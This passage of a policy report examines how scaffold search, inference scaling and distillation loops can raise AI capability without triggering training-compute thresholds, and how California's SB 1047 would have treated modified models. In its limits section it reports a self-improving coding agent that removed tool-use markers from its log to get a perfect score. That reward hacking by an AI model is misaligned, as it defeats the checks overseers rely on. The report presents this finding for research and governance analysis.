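The DGM's design is based on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding problems will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found the link weak. The correlation between the score the DGM uses to judge an agent and the best result among that agent's descendants was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

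The system scores an agent by dividing the number of problems that it and all its descendants have solved by the number they have tried. An agent with mediocre results of its own but successful descendants therefore gets more children. This estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. The system also tests agents one problem at a time, so it can quickly stop testing a poor one.

On 60 SWE-bench problems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent and the DGM 53.3 percent, a difference of two problems. The difference in processor time is more convincing, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 hours and the DGM 1,231. On the full set of 500 problems, with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the model, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. This 8.2-point gain is probably a better indication of what such a search adds to a reasonable scaffold than the DGM's 30-point gain.

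For Polyglot, Wang and colleagues used only open-weight models from Alibaba. A version of Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters wrote the edits, and a version with 30 billion parameters attempted the problems. The score rose from 20.3 to 30.5 percent. They spent about $5,000 on their experiments, including runs of two rival methods.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, report a much larger gain with a small open-weight model. Earlier systems showed the editing agent one failed attempt at a time. Theirs can also show it two attempts by the same agent at different problems, or attempts by two agents from separate branches at the same problem. These comparisons help the editor tell a general weakness from a chance failure. After 200 test attempts and 24 edits, the model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, went from 50.8 to 93.2 percent on 60 Polyglot problems. With the winning scaffold,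 it then solved 210 of the full 225, more than OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 on a public leaderboard.

The comparison with GPT-5 isn't fair if the winning scaffold runs the same tests that decide the score. The scaffold runs the exercise's test suite and repairs its answer up to five times. The usual Polyglot leaderboard rules let a model see test results once, and the DGM's agents never saw them. On SWE-bench, the same method gained 10 points, or six problems out of 60.

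Other work reduces the compute that the search needs, or has the agent search while it works on a problem. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) use the text of a proposed edit to predict whether it is worth pursuing before they run it. Live-SWE-agent, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its tools while working on a problem. Such a system has no separate improvement run before release that a rule could cover.

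### Moving a scaffold to another model

A scaffold is text, so anyone with the files can connect them to a different model. Zhang et al. and Liu et al. both tried this without editing the scaffold further.

| Search and test | Model used in the search | New model | Starting scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
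| DGM, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| DGM, Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| DGM, Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Mendel, SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Mendel, SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

For the DGM's Polyglot runs, the table lists the model that solved the problems. Claude wrote the edits.

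In the first row, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40 points from a scaffold that the DGM had developed around its predecessor. Anyone who tested it only with the starting scaffold would have badly underestimated it. The last two rows suggest that a search using a small, cheap model can still produce a scaffold that helps a stronger one.

Transfer isn't guaranteed, though. The gains on Polyglot were 1.3 and 1.2 points, or about three exercises each, yet Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalize. That scaffold probably made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models didn't have.

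Wang and colleagues also moved their scaffold from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5 and scored 57.3 percent on SWE-bench Lite, another set of 300 problems. The best verified entry by human engineers scored 56.7 percent, using a different model. The scaffold works well with GPT-5, but without a score for GPT-5 in the starting scaffold, it's unclear how much the search contributed.

### Counting the operations

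The DGM's modification compute is zero because no step changes the model's weights. The 80 rounds would add nothing to the total under a rule that counts only added training or under one that counts the whole ancestry.

The search does use a lot of inference. Zhang and colleagues give the cost in dollars but no token counts, so the number of operations has to be an estimate:

- Anthropic's list price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. At those prices, $22,000 buys between 1.5 billion tokens, if all are output, and 7.3 billion, if all are input.
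- Anthropic has not published the model's size. If it uses as many parameters per token as Llama 3.1-405B, each token takes 8.1 × 10^11 operations.
- The total is then between 1.2 × 10^21 and 5.9 × 10^21 operations.

The model's size is a guess, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several. A cruder calculation from the cost gives a rough ceiling. At $2 an hour, $22,000 rents an H100 chip for 11,000 hours, and at its rated speed the chip would perform about 4 × 10^22 operations in that time, or 0.4 percent of the European threshold of 10^25. If a law did count this inference, reaching the threshold would take 250 runs at that ceiling, costing $5.5 million, or about 1,700 runs at the upper token-based figure.

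The upper limit on compute is more certain for the Mendel system because Liu and colleagues report the hardware. They used eight H100 chips for 40 hours on Polyglot and 96 hours on SWE-bench. At the chips' rated speed, the two runs would total 1.2 × 10^21 and 2.8 × 10^21 operations, respectively. The true figures must be well below this, since chips run well below their rated speed when generating text. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $640 for the Polyglot run and $1,540 for the SWE-bench run.

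Once one person has used the compute to search for a better scaffold, everyone else can copy the result without using any model compute. Fine-tuning produces new weights for only one model, so improving a different model means training again. If someone publishes a scaffold that makes many open-weight models better at a dangerous task, all of those models become more useful for that task on the same day, while their training compute stays the same.

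The search is also hard to notice. A company that sells access to its model could in principle spot a customer running thousands of benchmark problems through it, but no such company is involved when the model has open weights and runs on the user's own chips.

### Limits, including an agent that cheated

Almost all of this evidence comes from programming. Programming suits the method because a machine can check the answers, as in self-training, and because editing a scaffold is itself a programming task. Liu and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to agents that do other kinds of work. Some of the discovered habits, such as checking an answer before submitting it, would presumably help elsewhere, but a search for a better laboratory assistant would need a reliable way to score laboratory work.

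The frozen model is another limit. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that every set of weights has a maximum performance that no scaffold can exceed, and that only changing the weights can raise it, as in SEAL, where the model writes its own training data. By the paper's own account, its data do not settle the question, which would require an experiment that holds the weights fixed and varies the scaffold on a larger scale.

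Liu and colleagues' results fit the idea of a ceiling. They repeated their SWE-bench search with Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is larger than Qwen3.6 and built for coding but weaker at general reasoning. Its score rose from 33.3 to 41.7 percent, a gain of five problems compared with six for Qwen3.6. The search did little to close the gap between the models, and Qwen3-Coder-Next still finished far behind.

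A ceiling is reassuring only if models are already close to it at release, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40-point gain shows that a model in a poor scaffold can be far below it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an agent could in principle rewrite its own training script and update the model, but they left this out because of the compute it would take. An agent that updated its model would no longer have zero modification compute.

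Finally, an agent can raise its score without getting better. Zhang and colleagues saw this in a side experiment where they had the DGM look for a fix to a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out a fake tool call and a fake result instead of using the tool. Their software put markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool, and treated a marker in the model's own text as a sign of faking. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly fixing the problem. Another was told not to change the markers, but it removed them from the log and got a perfect score after two edits.

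The agents couldn't see the checking code in that experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more common when they could.

The main SWE-bench search also had a possible leak, because o1 received the hidden tests for a failed problem when it proposed an improvement. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no hard-coded answers. The winning agent also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2 percent, and memorized SWE-bench answers could not explain that gain.

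## Spending more compute at inference: how far it replaces training

Part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain came from agents that made several attempts at a problem and kept the best one. Anyone who can run a model can use compute this way, without first searching for a better scaffold. Ansari found that no current threshold attaches a duty to this use of compute. The value of a threshold therefore depends partly on how far inference can replace training.

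### Longer reasoning, more attempts and search

The simplest way to spend more inference compute is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 learned to do this during training, and s1's "Wait" trick forces a model to keep reasoning. The extra tokens let the model split a problem into steps, notice a mistake and start again.

A user can also draw many separate answers and choose among them. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one try, the chance of at least one right answer in k tries is:

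- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 1 percent of tries has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one right answer in 100 tries, and a 99 percent chance in 500. The right answer still has to be identified among the wrong ones. When the answers are short, such as numbers, software can choose the most common one. This voting method works if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one, so it rarely helps with a problem that the model almost always gets wrong. A reliable checker helps even then, because one right answer is enough.

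Search methods use the results of earlier attempts to direct later ones. Tree search builds an answer step by step, scores the partial answers and mostly extends the promising ones. Evolutionary search keeps a collection of complete answers, has the model alter the better ones and tests the results. The DGM's archive worked this way, and so does AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a frozen model to look for better algorithms and mathematical constructions.

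In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) measured how much the method of choosing among a model's answers matters. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write 5,000 programs for each part of each problem in the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high-school students. The rules allow only 50 submissions per problem, so the system had to choose which programs to submit.

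| How the system picked its submissions | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277 |
| At random | 300 |
| Vote on the programs' outputs | 314 |
| Tournament judged by the model | 447 |

For the tournament, software grouped programs that gave identical outputs on test inputs. The model then compared representatives of different groups in pairs, and the system submitted programs from the groups with the most wins. This method scored high enough for a gold medal. With 50 programs per part instead of 5,000, it scored 332, still more than picking at random from 5,000 scored. The system also benefited from the contest's grader, which showed when it had fully solved a part.

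Feedback made a similar difference in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit repeated answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields. Repeated submission raised the score by 25.2 points when the models received automated feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Both figures overstate what a user would gain, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was right, and a user without the answer key wouldn't know which one to trust.

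### Lifting a model over the threshold

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, described two ways in which inference could undermine training-compute thresholds. The first concerns inference at deployment, when people use the finished model. Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27. The example roughly follows a rule of thumb from the same essay:

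- effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

For this model, that gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. By the same rule, it would need about 27 times the normal inference compute to match a model trained at the European threshold of 10^25, and about 720 times to match one trained at the American threshold of 10^26.

Few companies could afford 10,000 times the inference on every request. But Ord points out that someone may need high performance on only a handful of tasks, such as getting information about a chemical or biological weapon, and would pay the higher price only for those.

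Ord also noted that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more compute doesn't help, and that getting past it takes research. Ord still warned in the essay that inference could "break" the whole approach. The revised version from October 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says only that inference complicates the approach. It adds that models with more training can use extra inference too and will probably remain the most capable. Like Heim and Koessler's similar argument, this offers little reassurance that models with less training will stay below a fixed level of dangerous ability.

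### What it costs to save training

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how much training compute each technique could save and how much more inference compute it would take to keep performance the same. A later Epoch AI article, *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, reproduces their estimates in orders of magnitude. This section converts three of them into factors.

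| Technique | Largest saving in training compute | Extra inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling with a cheap check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Repeated sampling with an expensive check | 10 times | 28 times |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 40 times | 40 times |

Their general rule is that a developer can save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more compute on inference. Combining techniques can sometimes save more, but only one technique in their list could, by itself, make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^27. That technique is repeated sampling with a check that takes little compute, and it would need a million times the inference compute, compared with the 10,000 times that Ord's example assumed.

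Using a million times as much inference on a single question can be inexpensive. A model with 30 billion parameters uses 6 × 10^13 operations to write a 1,000-token answer, so a million answers take 6 × 10^19. One H100 chip running at its rated speed would finish in 17 hours, at a cost of about $33. The real cost would be several times higher, but it wouldn't deter anyone with one important question. For laboratory work, the lack of a cheap way to check the answers would be a bigger obstacle than the cost of inference. Hacking doesn't have this obstacle, because a computer can quickly test whether an attack works.

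In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's argument on public benchmark results. This was part of work on a proposed international agreement that would cap training compute. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. In every half-year period with enough data, scores rose with more tokens and then levelled off. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests they kept improving up to larger token budgets. At any token budget, models with more training compute scored higher.

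To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test that s1 also took, models trained with around 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with around 10^25 needed 111,300. These counts appear to be totals for the whole test. Ruiloba Portilla calls the difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. But the appendix bases that figure on these two token counts, and their ratio is 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so the lower figure seems to be right. Both figures are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

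The correction is small compared with the other uncertainties. Each group of models spans half an order of magnitude of training compute, so the real difference in training compute could be from 3 to 30 times. For most closed models, the training compute figures are also estimates.

Token counts may also overstate how much inference compute it takes to replace training, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses fewer operations per token. Under the Chinchilla study's recipe for using training compute efficiently, a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute is about 3.2 times smaller. If these models followed that recipe, 14.4 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the operations.

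### Where the larger model stays ahead

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b together with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, which allows a cleaner comparison. The smaller model took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train and the larger 4.9 × 10^24, about nine times as many, according to the Epoch AI estimates that Ruiloba Portilla used. The larger model scored higher on every test at every token budget.

How much each model gained from extra tokens depended on the task. On SciCode, which tests programming for scientific research, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. Both comparisons use only two settings per model, low and high reasoning effort. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the larger model benefits more from extra tokens on harder and longer tasks, while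 the smaller model can catch up on easier tasks.

The programming olympiad result fits that explanation. Samadi and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-20b 5,000 tries at each part, with no limit on submissions, but the extra sampling could not make up for nine times less training, and the model still fell short of a gold medal.

The European threshold would still not have caught the winner. Training gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 operations, about half the threshold. The model uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, so by the 2N rule, writing all the programs would have taken about 4.4 × 10^20 operations even if every program had run to the maximum of 120,000 tokens and every problem had 12 parts. That is less than 0.01 percent of the training compute, though it leaves out the tournament and the extra work on very long texts.

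Ruiloba Portilla's analysis also leaves out repeated sampling with filtering, the method behind that gold medal and the one with the widest range in Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates. The plateaus in the data are therefore for a model that answers each question in a single run.

### What longer runs achieved in 2026

McFadyen and colleagues gave models far more tokens than benchmarks usually allow and let them revise their answers. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 11.7 points on average, though they used only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Larger token budgets added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair whose usual budget is already large. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models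 tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

A related article, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the hacking results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones. This weakens the idea that inference can replace training, because extra inference widened the gap between stronger and weaker models.

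Some of this gain comes from letting a model finish long tasks it could already do, rather than from replacing training. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more compute on the same task from taking on a longer task that needs more steps. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would take. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a 14-hour task may therefore already have the ability to complete it.

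Very long runs eventually become inefficient. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with making separate attempts and keeping the best. It used Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The best of ten attempts has the same odds of beating a single new attempt, so separate attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

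Several of the four agents tested initially gained faster than the 400-point rate because they could build on their earlier work. By 100 million tokens, all four had dropped below that rate in the combined results for 14 problems. On one packing problem, splitting the 100 million tokens among three sessions worked better than using one long session or ten short ones. Users can therefore avoid some of the slowdown by restarting, at least on tasks like these, where software scores every attempt.

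### Amplification and distillation

Ord's second argument is about inference during development. A developer amplifies a model by giving it extra inference compute, then trains a new model of the same size to do as well without the extra compute. This training step is distillation, with the amplified model as the teacher. The developer then amplifies the new model and repeats the cycle.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its network suggested moves, and a tree search used the network thousands of times to find better ones. After every 25,000 games, training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. Ord calculates that 29 million games amounted to about 1,160 rounds of search and training. The final system had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, so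 even after those rounds it had learned only part of what the search could do.

For a language model, one round might look like this, using Qwen2.5-32B and invented but plausible quantities:

1. The model writes 100 solutions, each 10,000 tokens long, to each of a million problems. This takes 6.4 × 10^22 operations.
2. A program checks the solutions and keeps one correct solution for each problem the model has solved. Suppose that is half of them. The checking takes little computation.
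3. The model trains once on the 500,000 solutions. This takes 9.6 × 10^20 operations.
4. The improved model starts the next round, and can now solve some problems that it couldn't before.

Step 3 is training by any definition, but it accounts for only 1.5 percent of the operations, and the rest are inference. Ord reads the EU AI Act as counting this inference as training compute because it happens during training. If he is right, and the count includes Alibaba's original training, the model would cross the European threshold after about 100 rounds, compared with about 6,800 if only the weight updates count.

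If the chips ran at their rated speed and cost $2 an hour each, one such round would cost about $36,000. In practice it would cost several times more. Many companies could pay for that, so the main uncertainty is whether the rounds keep producing gains.

### Preconditions for the loop, and how far it has gone

Ruiloba Portilla found two trends that make the loop more practical. Developers are building smaller models and training them on more data than the Chinchilla recipe recommends, and the ratio of actual to recommended model size is falling by about 42 percent a year. Smaller models need less compute to generate training data. The cost of reaching a given score on a collection of benchmarks is also falling, by a median factor of 73 a year.

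The second figure is very uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla's other ways of averaging the data give 27 times or 32,000 times a year, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by only 5 to 10 times a year. In its main example, reaching about 27 percent on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, when it cost about a third as much. Cheaper chips also account for part of any fall in price, but they don't reduce the number of operations a regulator would count.

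Small, heavily trained models may also become more common. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) works out how to divide training compute when the developer knows that users will draw many samples. With a fixed inference budget, a model half the size can be sampled twice as many times. The paper's formulas favor models that are much smaller, and trained on much more text, than the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would give. Two models with the same training compute can therefore benefit very differently from repeated sampling, and this difference wouldn't show up in a count of training operations. The largest model in the study had under a billion parameters, so applying the result to models near the legal thresholds means extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested.

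These trends make the loop cheaper, but they don't show that anyone is running it, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. In October 2025, Ord wrote that no lab had yet been seen using the method successfully on language models. DeepSeek arguably completed one round, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,160, when it trained R1 partly on cleaned-up solutions from R1-Zero.

Research groups have since run several rounds on small models. In *Search-E1* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine alternated between reinforcement learning and learning from itself. Its accuracy rose from 41.5 to 44.0 percent over three cycles, with smaller gains in the later ones. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports four rounds with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose score on a mathematics test rose from 55.5 percent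 to 58.6, 61.2 and 62.1, then fell to 61.0. *LoOPSD* (2026) is closest to Ord's description. It amplifies a model by running some of its layers more than once, trains the ordinary version to match the result, and stops when it finds no other repetition that helps.

So far, the loops on language models have flattened after a few rounds, much as SEAL did. These models are all small, and larger ones with more varied problems might keep improving for longer. Go also had an advantage that most tasks lack, because its rules determine the winner.

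Developers can already train a model while it searches for solutions, if the problem has a reliable score. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) added reinforcement learning to an evolutionary search with open-weight models, and the combination consistently beat search alone on four hard problems. A model trained this way also searched better afterward with its weights frozen, so the weights had retained some of what the search found. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b set new records in mathematics, chip programming and biology by training on one problem at a time.

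Each of those records cost a few hundred dollars. At $2 an hour, $500 would rent an H100 for 250 hours, enough for at most 9 × 10^20 operations, or about 0.02 percent of the compute used to train the model. At least some of that compute is training, because the model's weights change while it works, even though the user sees a model taking a long time to answer one question.

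## California's SB 1047: a separate threshold for fine-tuned models

SB 1047, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was the first detailed attempt to regulate modified AI models. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, both houses had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill would have set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuned models and specified who was responsible when someone modified another company's model.

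The bill's duties applied to developers of "covered models". Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the weights from theft and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

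A model could become a covered model in two ways:

- **Initial training:** more than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices.
- **Fine-tuning a covered model:** at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million.

Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate was that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which is above the bill's 10^26 threshold, so the cost threshold would have been the stricter test for new models. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $21 million, which is above the bill's $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, so the operation count would have been the stricter test for fine-tuned models.

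From 2027, a state agency could have changed the bill's compute thresholds, measured in operations, but not its dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation. As computing became cheaper, increasingly large training runs would have fallen outside the bill. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* warned in July 2024 that the $100 million threshold might eventually make the bill ineffective.

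### Who answered for a modified copy

Copying or changing a covered model without creating a new one could produce a "covered model derivative", of which the bill listed four kinds.

| Kind of derivative | Example |
|---|---|
| "An unmodified copy of a covered model" | A company downloads the weights and runs them |
| A copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning" | A user gives the model access to new tools |
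| A copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million | A company trains the model further on chemistry papers |
| A copy "combined with other software" | A programmer builds a coding agent around the model |

The original developer was responsible for all four kinds of derivative, and the person who made the change had no duties. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it only had to be able to shut down the copies it controlled.

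The bill therefore applied to scaffolds without counting any compute. It also came close to addressing self-improvement directly by requiring developers to consider, in their safety protocols, whether the model could be used to modify models, or to create another covered model, in a way that might lead to critical harm. But all four kinds of derivative start with a copy of a covered model. A new model trained on a covered model's answers isn't a copy, so distillation seems to have fallen outside the definition of a derivative.

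The definition of a fine-tuned derivative also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Wiener added the $10 million minimum in August to protect people doing small fine-tuning jobs, but the final text applies it to derivatives as well. Under a literal reading, a $14 fine-tuning run like the one behind s1 would not have produced a fine-tuned derivative. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, which suggests that nobody intended this exclusion. The original developer would probably have remained responsible anyway, because the bill also applied to harm that the original model had materially enabled.

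### Why publishers of open weights objected

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use the model or revoke their access. Understanding AI argued that Meta could train a Llama model to refuse dangerous requests but probably couldn't stop someone from downloading it and removing the refusals through fine-tuning. If Meta were held responsible for the result, its only safe option might be to keep the weights private.

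Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that support open AI development, told Wiener that developers could not responsibly certify how other people would use their models. They compared this to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would write a ransom note with it. They objected particularly to having to specify tests that would provide "reasonable assurance" about derivatives.

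The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) supported the bill but had a similar doubt. In its June analysis, it noted that the original developer would have to guarantee a model's safety through fine-tuning of up to nearly a third of the original training compute, and wrote that "It is not clear that this is possible." According to leaked figures that the committee considered roughly right, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as much data, could start to change a model's behavior.

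The bill also voided any license or other contract that shifted liability from the developer to users in exchange for access to the model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones.

The August amendments addressed some of these objections. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, summarizes them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law that doesn't require a developer to foresee every harm. They also clarified that a developer would not be liable if a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model just as easily without the developer's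 help.

Those changes made compliance more realistic, but a publisher still had to judge in advance what strangers might do with its weights. Some supporters thought this was right, and that a company should not release a model if it could not do so safely. A publisher's ability to predict the results depends partly on whether long fine-tuning adds abilities or only brings out existing ones, which is still unsettled.

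### What the fine-tuning threshold would have caught

The bill covered a modified model only if it also covered the original model. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the bill did not cover it or anything made from it by ordinary fine-tuning. The bill defined "fine-tuning" as changing the weights of a covered model or its derivative, so further training of Llama would not have met that definition.

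*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* interprets the bill the same way. If the starting model had been trained with only 10^25 operations, later fine-tuning apparently would not have counted. Someone could have used another 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune Llama, nearly doubling its total, without any new duty. Fine-tuning with 7 × 10^25 operations would have brought the total above 10^26, but the bill had no rule for adding fine-tuning compute to the original training compute.

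Both s1 and DeepSeek-R1 would also have fallen outside the bill, because their base models were trained with less than 4 percent of the compute required for coverage. R1's score on the 2024 AIME, twice that of V3, would not have changed this. The Assembly committee noted that the most advanced models of the time had used only about a tenth of the required compute.

To see how the fine-tuning threshold would have worked, suppose a company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. That training costs $140 million at Heim and Koessler's price, so the bill would have covered the model. Other companies then modify it.

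| Modification | Operations | Cost | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with 5% of the original compute | 10^25 | $7 million | Original developer |
| Further training with 20% of the original compute | 4 × 10^25 | $28 million | The company that modified it |
| Two unconnected companies, one after the other, each add 10% | 2 × 10^25 each | $14 million each | Original developer |

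By a high estimate, DeepSeek spent five percent as much on R1 as on V3. A company could therefore run a training program on that scale, perhaps with a similar gain in mathematics, without having any duties under the bill. The bill also required cloud companies to check on customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, but a run of 10^25 operations would probably not have prompted a check.

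A company that uses 4 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model would itself count as a developer. It would need its own safety protocol, tests and yearly audit, even if the extra training achieved very little.

The two companies in the last row together add 4 × 10^25 operations, but the bill did not combine fine-tuning compute from different developers. Calvin explains that people who publish open models don't always disclose how much fine-tuning they have already done, so the amendments made each person responsible only for their own. He expected ordinary legal principles to stop people from deliberately splitting a run, but those principles would not have affected unrelated developers who each improved the previous one's model.

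### The draft that tested performance

Earlier versions of the bill tried to cover models that were as capable as large ones but took less compute to train. The May 2024 draft applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any model trained with enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks compared with a 10^26 model in 2024.

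The words "in 2024" fixed the standard at that year's level, so better training methods would bring models trained with less and less compute under the bill. Without those words, the standard would rise as the largest models improved. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) reported in its April analysis that the phrase had survived by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove it, but it was still in the May draft.

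A developer would have struggled to apply this test in advance. Many of the duties began before training, when there was no model to benchmark, and scaling laws predict scores on particular benchmarks poorly. The developer would also have had no model for comparison, since *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* found no known model above 10^26 operations even at the end of 2024. The draft also did not specify which benchmarks counted, so whether two models, such as V3 and R1, were "similar" could have depended on the benchmark chosen.

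The performance test might not have helped much with modified models. The draft treated a modified copy of any model as a derivative, however much compute the change used, and exempted derivatives from most requirements. The test would mainly have covered efficient models that developers trained from scratch.

Wiener removed the performance test in early June, after heavy criticism, and added the $100 million requirement. The bill's June 5 text also introduced the first fine-tuning threshold, under which a model stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the compute used for the original. Later that month, the Assembly committee's amendments replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations and made whoever crossed that threshold responsible for the new model.

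For a model trained with 10^26 operations, a 25 percent threshold is almost the same as the fixed one. For a model trained with 10^27, it would be 2.5 × 10^26 operations, more than eight times the fixed threshold. SB 1047 kept the fixed threshold, while the European Union later chose a relative one. The same committee amendments closed a loophole that would have let a company copy its own model onto other machines and call the copy an exempt derivative.

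### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that the key question was whether to regulate models by the cost and amount of computation behind them or by the risks they posed. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, while applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

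Later results from fine-tuning, scaffolds and extra inference support Newsom's point about smaller models. But they are a better argument for extending the bill than for rejecting it, since the veto left both large and small models without its safeguards. Regulating by actual risk also requires a rule for choosing which models to test, and Newsom did not propose one. The performance test was a step toward such a rule, but Wiener had already dropped it under pressure from critics.

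Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release that included statements from the three sponsoring groups. Wiener complained that Newsom accused the bill both of going too far and of not going far enough, and called the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". Wiener also said that AI companies' voluntary commitments are unenforceable and that the governor's office could have raised its concerns in time to amend the bill. Calvin called the veto a "dangerous gamble" with public safety. Neither Wiener nor the sponsors directly answered the argument about smaller models.

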